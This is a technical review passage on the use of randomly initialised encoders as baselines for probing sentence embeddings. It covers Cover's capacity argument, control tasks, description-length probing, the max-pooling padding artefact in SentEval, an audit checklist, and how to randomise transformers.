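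The share of labellings that a linear classifier can fit is exactly one half when N = 2d, for any d. When d is large, the share falls steeply around N = 2d, which is why Cover called 2d the natural capacity of a linear classifier. Orhan (2014) derives a normal approximation for this share in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. By that approximation, a probe with 4,096 dimensions can fit about 98% of the labellings of 8,000 points but only about 1% of the labellings of 8,400.

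TREC has roughly 5,500 training questions, which Conneau and Kiela round to 6,000. The theorem covers two classes, so this example separates one question type from all the others. With 300 dimensions, the threshold is 600 and the probe can fit fewer than 1 in 10^1000 of the possible labellings. With 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is 8,192 and the probe can fit practically all of them. The probe's added constant acts as one more dimension, which makes no difference here.

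The same holds for product reviews, where each cross-validation fold has about 3,600 training sentences. Film reviews have about 9,900 per fold, which is above the threshold at 4,096 dimensions, and the probing tasks have 100,000 training examples, which is far above it.

### Why a perfect fit can predict nothing

If the 5,500 training labels came from coin tosses, the probe with 4,096 dimensions would still fit them all, but it would get only half of the new questions right. Cover called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training labels put it on different sides. This happens exactly when a boundary that fits the labels can pass through the point, so the count above also gives the probability of ambiguity. For random labels and large d, this probability is close to 1 up to N = 2d and about d/(N − d) for larger N. Nearly every new TREC question would be ambiguous with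 4,096 dimensions. With 300 dimensions, about 6% would be ambiguous in the rare cases where the probe could fit the labels.

On the product reviews, with 4,096 dimensions and only 3,600 training sentences, all three random encoders scored slightly higher than the 300-dimensional bag of embeddings. This goes against the advice in a 37steps blog post on pattern recognition to avoid having more dimensions than training examples. Cover's calculation averages over random labellings, and he noted that it leaves out two things that help in practice: members of a category tend to lie close together, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories. SentEval's L2 penalty and early stopping also favour boundaries with small weights. Cover's count therefore gives a limit on what a probe could memorize but does not predict its accuracy on new sentences.

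### What a random projection cannot add

The principle from Cover that Wieting and Kiela rely on requires a nonlinear mapping, but BOREP's multiplication by a random matrix W is linear. Suppose the encoder uses mean pooling and no ReLU. If m is the mean of the word embeddings, the sentence vector is Wm, and a probe with weights v computes

v · (Wm) = (Wᵀv) · m

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. Wᵀv is a list of 300 numbers, so a probe on m itself could have used it as its weights and produced the same output for every sentence. In the earlier example, W had the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), and the mean embedding of "good not film" was (0, 2/3). A probe on the projected vector with weights (1, 2, 3) gives −2/3, and so does a probe on the mean embedding with weights (4, −1).

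Every rule available to the small probe is also available to the large one, because a random W with at least 300 rows almost certainly loses no information. The two probes therefore have exactly the same decision rules available. Cover's formula with d = 4,096 doesn't apply to these vectors, because they all lie in a 300-dimensional subspace and any 301 of them are linearly dependent. The threshold on TREC is still 600.

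This is a derivation. Separate results for mean-pooled BOREP would have tested it directly, but Wieting and Kiela did not report them. They did run a similar test, in which they multiplied the finished InferSent and SkipThought sentence vectors by a random matrix with 24,576 rows to match the length of some very long random encoders' vectors. By the same algebra, this projection should not change scores on single-sentence tasks, apart from the effects of fitting the probe. The table shows the projected score minus the original one.

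| Encoder | MR | CR | MPQA | SUBJ | SST2 | TREC | SICK-R | SICK-E | MRPC | STSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent-3 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −9.0 | +1.8 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| SkipThought | −4.2 | −2.3 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −2.3 | 0.0 | −2.9 | +1.8 | −1.7 | −1.9 |

InferSent-3's scores on the six single-sentence tasks changed by an average of −0.1, as predicted. SkipThought's fell by two points on average. The projection removed nothing from its vectors, so the probe could still have represented the rule it had found before, and the loss must have come from the fitting. The nine-point drop on SICK-R is probably also a fitting failure, or a misprint, because both encoders improved on SICK-E, which uses the same sentence pairs.

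### Where the gains come from

BOREP averaged 1.9 points more than the bag of embeddings, so something other than the number of dimensions must explain the difference on single-sentence tasks. Max pooling and ReLU are the obvious candidates, since both are nonlinear. With mean pooling and a ReLU, BOREP followed by logistic regression is a neural network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units and fixed first-layer weights, so the random matrix could equally be considered part of the classifier.

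Conneau and Kiela found that adding a trained hidden layer on top of mean GloVe embeddings raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.3% on SST2, from 91.2% to 92.2% on SUBJ and from 83.0% to 85.2% on TREC. BOREP scored 81.8%, 91.9% and 88.8% on the same tasks. Excluding TREC and SICK-E, where BOREP gained much more, both methods improved on the bag of embeddings by about one point on average across the six remaining classification tasks. A hidden layer did not improve InferSent or SkipThought, whose vectors were already long.

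Extra dimensions can also help by changing how the probe is fitted, even if they don't allow any new decision rules. With 4,096 rows in W, the probe can spread a rule over more weights, and the sum of their squares falls to between a quarter and a fifth of what it was, so the same L2 penalty is that much weaker. Choosing the penalty on validation data can mostly undo this, but the optimizer's effect is harder to correct. Adam moves each weight by a similar amount at each step whatever the size of the gradient, so 4,096 weights moving together can change the prediction faster than 300. If training stops early, the two probes may have reached different solutions.

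Sentence-pair tasks are different because the probe also receives the nonlinear features |u − v| and u ∗ v. For the third row of the toy matrix, the product feature is

(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁

The original vectors supplied only u₁v₁ and u₂v₂. The projection adds products across dimensions, so a linear probe can now relate the first number in one sentence's vector to the second number in the other's. Vectors of 300 numbers have 45,150 such combinations (counting u₁v₂ + u₂v₁ as one), of which the plain pair features provide 300 and the projected ones 4,096. The projection also increases the number of absolute differences, because each row of W measures the difference between the sentences in a new direction.

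Mean-pooled BOREP can therefore gain on pair tasks even without a ReLU. It scored higher than the bag of embeddings by 5.3 points on SICK-R, 4.0 on SICK-E and 1.0 on MRPC, but 2.0 points lower on STSB. The improvement of both projected encoders on SICK-E also fits this explanation. The STSB results don't, so extra pair features evidently don't always help with a few thousand training pairs.

### From 512 to 24,576 dimensions

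Wieting and Kiela tested all three random encoders with 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 24,576 dimensions. Scores generally rose with the number of dimensions, and on SUBJ, TREC and SST2 they still seemed to be rising at the largest size. Wieting and Kiela thought overfitting was probable on STSB and, with BOREP, on SICK-E. At the largest size, a probe on sentence pairs has 98,304 inputs, while SICK-E has only 4,500 training pairs.

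| Encoder | TREC, 4,096 | TREC, 24,576 | SICK-E, 4,096 | SICK-E, 24,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOREP | 88.8 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| RandLSTM | 86.5 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 83.0 |
| ESN | 87.9 | 92.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| InferSent-3 (projected to 24,576) | 90.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 85.9 |

BOREP's decline on SICK-E must begin late, since its score is still higher at 24,576 dimensions than at 4,096. The ESN gained 4.3 points on TREC and overtook InferSent-3.

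Wieting and Kiela observe that the gap between random and trained encoders seems to shrink at 24,576 dimensions, and they call the comparison fair because all the vectors are equally long. On single-sentence tasks, however, the comparison favours the random encoders. The probe can learn the same decision rules from the projected InferSent vectors as from the original 4,096 numbers, whereas a larger ESN computes thousands of new functions of the sentence. A fair test would train an InferSent with 24,576 outputs instead of projecting a smaller one.

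For someone who only needs features, the sweep supports Wieting and Kiela's advice to project a small or medium-sized dataset to a very high dimension when time is short. The main drawback is memory use. At four bytes per number, 10,000 sentence vectors of this length take up about one gigabyte.

### Random word embeddings as well

All the random encoders so far used pretrained word embeddings. Wieting and Kiela also drew the embeddings at random, so that only the probe was trained. They tried the same six initialization schemes as before. The table gives the average over the ten downstream tasks for the scheme with the highest average.

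| Encoder | Length of word embedding | Length of sentence vector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of random embeddings | 300 | 300 | 70.3 |
| RandLSTM | 300 | 4,096 | 74.6 |
| BOREP | 300 | 4,096 | 76.9 |
| Bag of random embeddings | 4,096 | 4,096 | 78.5 |
| Bag of GloVe embeddings | 300 | 300 | 79.9 |

Longer random embeddings raised the average by about eight points. Random vectors don't encode meaning, but the probe can still detect which words occurred if the pooled vector is long enough. The higher average is within 1.4 points of GloVe's. It also exceeds the averages of both random encoders, which use only 300 random numbers per word.

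Wieting and Kiela estimate that pretrained embeddings add 5.4 points per task. They compared the best pretrained result with the best fully random result on each task, but excluded the bag of 4,096-dimensional embeddings. Including it reduces the difference to 3.9 points.

The benefit was largest on sentiment and smallest on paraphrase and entailment. Wieting and Kiela explain that a sentiment probe can't use a word absent from the training data, because the word's random vector carries no meaning. A similarity probe can still use the word if it occurs in both sentences, because its vector is the same in each. Classifying question types may depend even less on rare words, since TREC questions reuse a small set of words such as "who" and "how". The bag of 4,096-dimensional random embeddings scored 85.0% on TREC, against 81.5% for GloVe.

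These experiments also show that fitting the probe can fail badly. With 300-dimensional random embeddings, accuracy on TREC ranged from 59.2% to 72.4% across the six schemes. On product reviews, two of the schemes scored exactly 63.8% with every seed, which is what a probe gets by always predicting the most common class. All six schemes produce unrelated random vectors, so the likely cause is scale. If the embedding values are tiny, the probe's weights have to become very large, and training may stop before they do.

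### A ledger for four tasks

The table orders the scores from the least learning to the most. The second row uses the normal initialization scheme, and the fourth gives the best score among the three random encoders on each task.

| System | Length | MR | CR | TREC | SICK-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (most common class) | – | 50.0 | 63.8 | 21.2 | 56.7 |
| Bag of random embeddings | 4,096 | 72.1 | 77.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
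| Bag of GloVe embeddings | 300 | 77.3 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| Best random encoder, with GloVe | 4,096 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 88.8 | 83.1 |
| InferSent-3 | 4,096 | 79.7 | 83.4 | 90.8 | 84.1 |

On film reviews, InferSent-3 scores 29.7 points above chance, while a probe on random word vectors scores 22.1 points above chance. On TREC, the margins are 69.6 and 63.8 points. A classifier that can tell words apart can therefore achieve most of the improvement over chance on these tasks by learning from the labels.

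The number of dimensions drops from 4,096 to 300 and then goes back up, so the difference between adjacent rows doesn't always show the effect of a single ingredient. Between adjacent rows, GloVe appears to lower the TREC score by 3.5 points, but at 300 dimensions, replacing random embeddings with GloVe raises it from 70.6% to 81.5%. On film reviews, GloVe adds 5.2 points between adjacent rows and 14.9 points at equal length. No single number for GloVe's contribution is correct, because it depends on how many dimensions the probe has without GloVe.

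A row for 4,096-dimensional GloVe embeddings, which Wieting and Kiela suggest might rival InferSent when pooled, would help. The nearest result is from Arora and colleagues, who got 79.6% on film reviews with 1,600 dimensions. That is almost the same as InferSent-3, but the set-up was different and the training text suited the task.

The last step in the ledger also understates the effect of training, because it subtracts the score of the best random encoder instead of the score of the matched one, RandLSTM.

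### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, replaced the labels instead of the encoder's weights. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe receives the vector of one word in a sentence and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. The probe can only learn these tags by memorizing them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

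Their experiment used ELMo as the encoder. On its first recurrent layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way of limiting such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

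Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls by also running both tasks on an untrained bidirectional LSTM that took ELMo's trained word embeddings as input. The scores below are for the linear probe.

| Encoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is 0.3 points more accurate than one on an untrained network, but it is over ten points worse at learning random tags. This suggests that it relies less on recognizing individual words and more on something that training produced. A trained and a random encoder can therefore get similar scores for different reasons.

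The untrained network's selectivity of 20.6 shows why this measure is not enough on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent overview of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that a representation encodes the property. The untrained network's representation may encode it, since the word embeddings contain a good deal of grammar, but the LSTM's weights had learned nothing. Selectivity measures how much the probe relies on memorizing, so a random encoder is needed to show how much the encoder's training contributed.

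The design of control tasks is also open to dispute. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe looked the least selective when measured with a control task and the most selective on another measure, apparently because the representations contain the word identities that the control task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a task with one fixed tag per word does not resemble language.

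Sentence classification needs a different control because few sentences occur twice. If each sentence had its own random label, the labels in the test set would be unpredictable and every encoder would score at chance. The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs. For instance, a researcher could randomly assign each of the 1,000 target words in the word-content task to one of two classes and have the probe predict the class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) similarly adapts the method to the internal states of language models working through a problem. Its probes might succeed just by detecting how far along the model is, so one control gives all states at the same position the same random label.

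### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort, for example if one needs ten times as many training examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this effort together with accuracy. Imagine that Alice has labelled sentences and Bob has only the sentence vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability p, that label takes −log₂ p bits to send. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

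Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so its cost has to enter the total. In what Voita and Titov call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, which roughly doubles the amount sent.
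4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

The total code length is short if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. A second version, the variational code, directly includes the information in the probe's weights in the total. In their experiments the two versions gave mostly consistent results, and the online one is easier to run because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

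Voita and Titov first repeated the control-task experiment. On ELMo's word embeddings, before any recurrent layer, their probe with two hidden layers scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so selectivity would be negative. The online code, however, took 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. They tried ten sizes of probe on these embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the sizes, but the description length was shorter for the real tags at all ten.

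They then compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random matrices in all higher layers. The table gives results for the embeddings alone and for the first recurrent layer of each version, with code lengths in kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: trained | Code: embeddings | Code: random | Code: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
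| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 60 | 65 | 51 |

For parts of speech, the trained and random versions differ by 2.1 points in accuracy, but the random version's code is about 50% longer. For coreference, which asks whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the random layers raised accuracy by 0.8 points over the embeddings but still made the code longer, because the gain in accuracy did not offset the extra examples the probe needed.

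Voita and Titov conclude that context helps the random model at most half as much as the trained one. They measure help by the compression ratio, which is the length of a code without any probe divided by the length of the actual code, and by this measure the claim holds for every task in the table. It doesn't hold for every task when help is measured in bits saved. The random layers then achieve 62% of the trained model's improvement over the embeddings for parts of speech and 68% for grammatical relations, but only 12% for types of phrase.

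Description length replaces accuracy as the score and is used alongside a random encoder. A code length of 294 kilobits is hard to interpret without knowing that training reduces it to 192. Its advantage for long sentence vectors is that it penalizes extra dimensions that only help the probe memorize, because the probe then learns more slowly from the early blocks and the code gets longer. The blocks would need changing for SentEval's smaller datasets, since 0.1% of TREC's training set is five or six questions, too few for most draws to include every question type.

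## Errors that distort the comparison

The gap between InferSent and its matched random encoder averaged 2.8 points. Several common evaluation errors can change a score by at least that much. The least obvious comes from the zeros used to pad short sentences.

### Max pooling over padding

The encoder's output for each padded position in a batch is a vector of zeros. If max pooling includes these positions, zero replaces every negative maximum. Suppose the two words of "great phone" have the states (−0.3, 0.4) and (−0.1, 0.2). Max pooling gives the phrase the vector (−0.1, 0.4) when it is encoded alone. In a batch with a three-word sentence, padding adds a third position, (0, 0), and the phrase's vector becomes (0, 0.4).

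The damage comes from how SentEval forms its batches. For MR, CR, SUBJ and MPQA, the code that Facebook released sorts the sentences by length and then, within each length, by label, with class 0 before class 1. Here are six sentences in that order, in batches of two:

| Sentence | Words | Class | Batch | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | A | no |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A | no |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | B | yes |
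| 4 | 3 | 0 | B | no |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | C | no |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | C | no |

Padding occurs only in batches that mix sentence lengths. The shorter sentences in such a batch come from the end of their length group, so they mostly belong to class 1. A test sentence's label therefore influences its vector, and the probe can use this to recover the label. Cross-validation does not prevent this, because SentEval encodes the whole collection before splitting it.

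Wieting and Kiela counted the affected sentences:

| | MR | CR | MPQA | SUBJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with altered vectors | 23% | 59% | 8% | 23% |
| Share of these in class 1 | 91% | 82% | 70% | 92% |

By these figures, a classifier given only whether padding had altered each vector could score about 69% on MR (chance is 50.0%) and 74% on CR (chance is 63.8%). CR is affected most because each change in sentence length corrupts roughly one batch, and CR is small enough to have few batches.

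Wieting and Kiela write that longer sentences get the zeros, but padding is added to the shorter ones. They found a correlation of 0.0 between sentence length and class on CR. The zeros can still depend on the class because of the sort order. They then ran three encoders that pool over padding, with and without sorting. GenSen is an encoder trained on several tasks at once.

| Task | RandLSTM, sorted | RandLSTM, unsorted | InferSent, sorted | InferSent, unsorted | GenSen, sorted | GenSen, unsorted |
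|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 81.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
| CR | 84.0 | 79.2 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 84.2 |
| MPQA | 89.4 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| SUBJ | 93.0 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| SST2 | 81.2 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.9 |

Sorting raised RandLSTM's score by 4.5 points on film reviews and 4.8 on product reviews. Without sorting, RandLSTM scored within half a point of its main results, even though the unsorted runs included padding and the main results exclude it. Padding zeros that are unrelated to the class therefore do little harm. Zeroing the negative values of every sentence with a ReLU also did not reproduce the improvement from sorting.

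On SST2, sorting slightly lowered the scores of RandLSTM and GenSen. Only 3.5% of the sentences in SST2's training set had altered vectors, and 94% of those were in class 1. In the much smaller test set, 75% of sentences had altered vectors but only 61% of those were in class 1, so a probe that had learned the cue would often have misclassified them.

The artefact can shrink or widen the gap between trained and random encoders. If both encoders pool over padding, it can hide the effect of training. On MR, InferSent trails RandLSTM by 0.1 points with sorting and leads by 2.7 without it. If only the trained encoder pools over padding, the comparison overstates the benefit of training. InferSent's published 86.3% on CR is 7.6 points above a padding-free RandLSTM, while the corrected InferSent-3 is only 4.7 points above it. The artefact can also reverse the ranking of two trained encoders. On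 MR, GenSen leads InferSent by 1.1 points with sorting and trails it by 1.8 without it.

InferSent's scores in the 2017 comparison contain this artefact, but it is unclear whether the untrained LSTM had the same advantage. The LSTM's 77.5% on MR is close to the unsorted figure above, but its 81.3% on CR is about midway between the sorted and unsorted figures. If the LSTM benefited less than InferSent, padding accounts for part of that year's 3.1-point gap.

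A simple test is to encode a short sentence alone, then in a batch with a much longer one. Its two vectors should agree up to rounding error. Another check is to rerun the evaluation with a different batch size, which should not change the score.

Max pooling needs to exclude padded positions. In Facebook's InferSent code, version 1, the default, pools over the padding. Version 2 excludes it by changing every value of exactly zero to minus one billion before taking the maximum. This assumes that only padding produces exact zeros, which is false for an encoder that applies a ReLU to its word states. If every word has a zero in some dimension, the pooled value there becomes minus one billion. Using the sentence lengths to identify padded positions is safer. Padding doesn't distort mean pooling as long as the program divides by the true length, as both versions of InferSent do.

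### The disagreement over replaced words

On SOMO, the replaced-word task, Wieting and Kiela got 49.7% with RandLSTM, which is chance. Conneau and colleagues had reported 73.3% for an untrained max-pooled LSTM and credited biases in its architecture. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | 2018 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | fastText | GloVe |
| Encoder | two layers of 512 units | one layer of 2,048 units in each direction |
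| Probe | one hidden layer, or logistic regression | logistic regression |
| Padding in max pooling | not described | excluded |

The probe can't be the cause, since logistic regression still gave 73.0% in 2018. The embeddings are unlikely to be the cause, because averaging them gives near-chance scores in both studies. It isn't clear that a smaller encoder would do better, though nobody has tested whether the second random layer matters.

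Other encoders that the two studies have roughly in common help to narrow it down. All the scores below come from logistic regression.

| Encoder | SOMO, 2018 | SOMO, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of word embeddings | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| SkipThought training, last state | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Entailment training, max pooling | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained LSTM, max pooling | 73.0 | 49.7 |

The studies roughly agree on the first two rows but disagree on the two with max pooling. One of those two is a trained encoder, so an unlucky draw of random weights would not explain the pattern. The 2018 scores also look odd on their own. With the hidden-layer probe, seven of the eight max-pooled LSTMs scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, whether they were trained on translation, parsing or copying, or not trained at all. On tree depth, the same seven ranged from 44.6% to 63.8%. The narrow range in the first set of scores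 suggests that the probe relied on one cue that max pooling makes available regardless of training.

Padding might explain the score, since it affects max pooling but not the mean or the last state. The first version of InferSent, by some of the same researchers, pooled over it. However, the SOMO sentences have only 24 different lengths, from 5 to 28 words. If the program sorted the 100,000 training sentences by length and used batches of 64, at most 23 of about 1,560 batches would mix lengths, which is too few to teach a probe much. Padding could explain the score only if the batches were formed in some other way that still depended on the class.

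Neither paper explains the disagreement, so padding remains an untested hypothesis. Testing it would take little compute, because a random encoder needs no training. The test would involve building the 2018 encoder, running it on SOMO with and without padding in the pooling, and repeating both runs with the sentences in a different order. Until someone reproduces the 73.3% and that encoder's high score on swapped neighbours, both are poor evidence for any claim about LSTMs.

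### Unequal embeddings, vector lengths and classifiers

A mismatch in word embeddings is easy to overlook when the trained and random encoders both use good ones. Wieting and Kiela list two versions of InferSent that exclude padding, a released one with fastText embeddings and their own with GloVe. The fastText version averages 85.1 and the GloVe version 84.5, and on SICK-E they differ by 2.2 points. Anyone who compared the fastText version with random encoders built on GloVe would wrongly attribute those points to training. SkipThought's older embeddings have the opposite effect and make the trained encoder look worse.

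Vector length causes a similar problem, because a probe on a longer vector usually scores higher. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, trained word embeddings of increasing size on Wikipedia and averaged them. On six classification tasks, two trained encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder (512 dimensions) and Sent2Vec (700), had little or no advantage over averages of the same length. A comparison with the usual 300-dimensional average would have made both encoders look better than they were.

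Normalization can matter even more when the evaluation uses cosine similarity without a probe. Take the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, because the large first number dominates, although it is the same in both. Subtracting the mean vector leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. Eger and colleagues subtracted the mean in each dimension, divided by the standard deviation and scaled every vector to length 1. They then correlated the cosines with human similarity ratings on the STSB test set:

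| Sentence vector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of GloVe embeddings | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Mean of word2vec embeddings, 300 numbers | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| InferSent | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sent2Vec | 0.67 | 0.71 |

InferSent's lead over the GloVe average shrank from 0.26 to 0.05, so a few lines of arithmetic could supply most of the trained encoder's apparent benefit. The same cause may partly explain the untrained LSTM's correlation of only 0.39 on STS14, which also came from cosines.

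With a fitted probe, normalization still helped most of the nine encoders Eger and colleagues tested, but usually by much less, and it changed how some of them ranked. They recommend tuning it for each encoder and task. For a matched comparison, normalization should be an option for both encoders, and the mean and standard deviation should come from the training data alone.

Changing the classifier helps some encoders more than others. Eger and colleagues cite results in which switching from logistic regression to a network with a hidden layer raised GenSen's score by 3.4 points and InferSent's by 2.2. A table that mixes the two classifiers can therefore contain differences as large as the gap being measured. Eger and colleagues suggest reporting results for both, because a ranking found with logistic regression may not hold for the stronger classifiers people use in practice.

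The choice of encoders also affects conclusions about the tests. In the 2018 study, word content was the probing task that correlated most consistently with downstream scores. When Eger and colleagues calculated the correlations for eleven encoders from another study, word content had the lowest average, 0.04, and sentence length the highest, 0.83. Neither result reliably shows what downstream tasks require in general.

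### Tuning, selection and seeds

To see how much tuning for each task mattered, Wieting and Kiela also selected one setting by its validation accuracy on the classification tasks and another by its validation correlation on the similarity tasks. They ran both on all ten tasks. The averages are as follows:

| Encoder | Tuned for each task | One setting, chosen by accuracy | One setting, chosen by correlation |
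|---|---|---|---|
| BOREP | 81.8 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| RandLSTM | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| ESN | 82.7 | 82.1 | 82.0 |

Wieting and Kiela conclude that tuning for each task brings little or no benefit. This is right for classification, since the ESN lost only 0.1 points on average on the eight tasks scored by accuracy, with the setting chosen by accuracy. Its average over all ten tasks fell by 0.6, almost entirely because of the two similarity tasks. That drop removes more than half of the ESN's one-point lead over RandLSTM, so the ranking among random encoders depends partly on tuning, though their high scores in general do not.

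Taking the best of three random encoders on each task also favors the random side. Even if all three were equally good, the highest score would tend to be lucky. The highest of three independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If single-seed scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, this adds about 0.4 points with one seed per encoder, or 0.2 with averages over five seeds. The gap is 1.7 points to the best random encoder and 2.8 points to the matched one, so luck explains little of the difference. Most of it must come from real differences between the encoders, including the ESN's larger search.

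Selection can favour training just as easily. In the study that trained encoders on sixteen single tasks, the random baseline varied by 0.4 points between seeds. If all sixteen trained encoders were no better than random and varied by the same amount, the best would still be expected to beat the random average by 0.7 points. The best encoder, trained on language modelling, led by 2.2 points, well above what selection alone would be expected to produce. A half-point lead for the best of many trained variants is little evidence that training helped.

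Using a single seed is riskiest on TREC, where RandLSTM's scores varied most. Extra seeds do not remove the uncertainty that comes from the test set. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparing the two encoders question by question reduces this error because both are tested on the same questions.

### Auditing a published comparison

1. Find the pooling code. If it takes a maximum, check that it excludes padding for both encoders, and encode one short sentence alone and in a mixed batch.
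2. Look up the word embeddings, including their version and the treatment of unknown words. "Pretrained embeddings" on both sides is not enough.
3. Write down the length of each sentence vector. If the trained encoder has 4,096 numbers and the baseline has 300, the difference in scores is not the gap.
4. Check that both sides have the same classifier, normalization and tuning of the penalty. For scores based on cosines, ask for results after normalization.
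5. Count the settings tried on each side, and find out whether validation or test scores decided between them.
6. Identify which random encoder the paper subtracts. If it is the best of several, recalculate the gap with the one that matches the trained architecture.
7. Look for the number of seeds and the standard deviation, then compare the gap with the error that the size of the test set alone would cause.
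8. Compare the plain baselines with those in other papers. If the mean of the embeddings agrees but a random encoder differs by 20 points, suspect the code before drawing conclusions about the architecture.

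## Running the comparison on transformers

InferSent and its random counterpart could use the same GloVe embeddings because training didn't change them. A transformer learns its word vectors along with its other weights, so anyone building a random version has to decide whether those vectors count as part of the encoder.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in its embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. BERT-base, a widely used model, has twelve blocks and vectors of 768 numbers. Averaging the token vectors that come out of any block gives a sentence vector for the probe.

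### Randomizing everything or only the blocks

Full randomization redraws every weight, including the embedding table, so the gap measures everything pretraining contributed. Block randomization keeps the trained embedding table and redraws only the blocks, so the gap measures what trained blocks add to word vectors that are already good. This second gap is the closer counterpart of InferSent's score minus RandLSTM's.

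Suppose a probe scores 84% on the trained model, 80% when only the blocks are random and 70% when everything is random. Pretraining adds 14 points in total, ten from the embedding table and four from the blocks.

A third baseline, the plain average of the trained embeddings with no blocks, is useful because random blocks can damage good vectors. If that average scored 83% in the example, the trained blocks would improve on the embeddings by one point. The other three points of the gap between trained and random blocks would come from the random blocks lowering the score.

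BERT also learns a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's vector. Block randomization can keep these position vectors or redraw them, and the write-up should state which.

The choice matters because a trained embedding table already contains a lot of information about concepts. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, in the vectors of single tokens from four current language models. For each concept, they took 50 example tokens, found the dimensions whose sign, plus or minus, set those tokens apart from the rest of the vocabulary, and scored tokens by how many of these signs matched. In the embedding table, a token belonging to the concept outranked a random other token at least 99.5% of the time on average. A layer deep in the network did about equally well, differing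 by at most 0.4 points. They seem to have used the same example tokens to choose the dimensions and to test them, so the absolute figures are probably too high. The comparison between the table and the layer is fairer because both had the same advantage.

Other baselines are possible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in research on neural networks, lists several:

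- Shuffled labels show whether the vectors predict the labels at all.
- Partially trained checkpoints show how late in training a result appears.
- Random rotations of the vectors show whether a result depends on individual dimensions.

Rotations are useless with L2-penalized logistic regression, because they leave its best fit unchanged and every rotated model would tie with the trained one.

### How token identity survives random blocks

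One might expect twelve random blocks to scramble the words beyond recognition. They don't, mainly because of residual connections, which add a step's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*, write the original form of a block as

X′ = LN(X + MHA(X))

output = LN(X′ + FFN(X′))

where X holds one vector per token, MHA is the attention step, FFN is the feed-forward network and LN is layer normalization, which rescales each vector.

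Suppose every addition is an unrelated random vector one third as long as the vector it joins. The sum then has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 1/9), or 0.949, with the vector before the addition, and rescaling doesn't change this. Twelve blocks make 24 additions, so each token's final vector would have a correlation of roughly 0.949^24, or 0.28, with its original embedding. Two unrelated vectors of 768 numbers typically have a correlation of only about 0.04, so the final vector would still be clearly related to the embedding.

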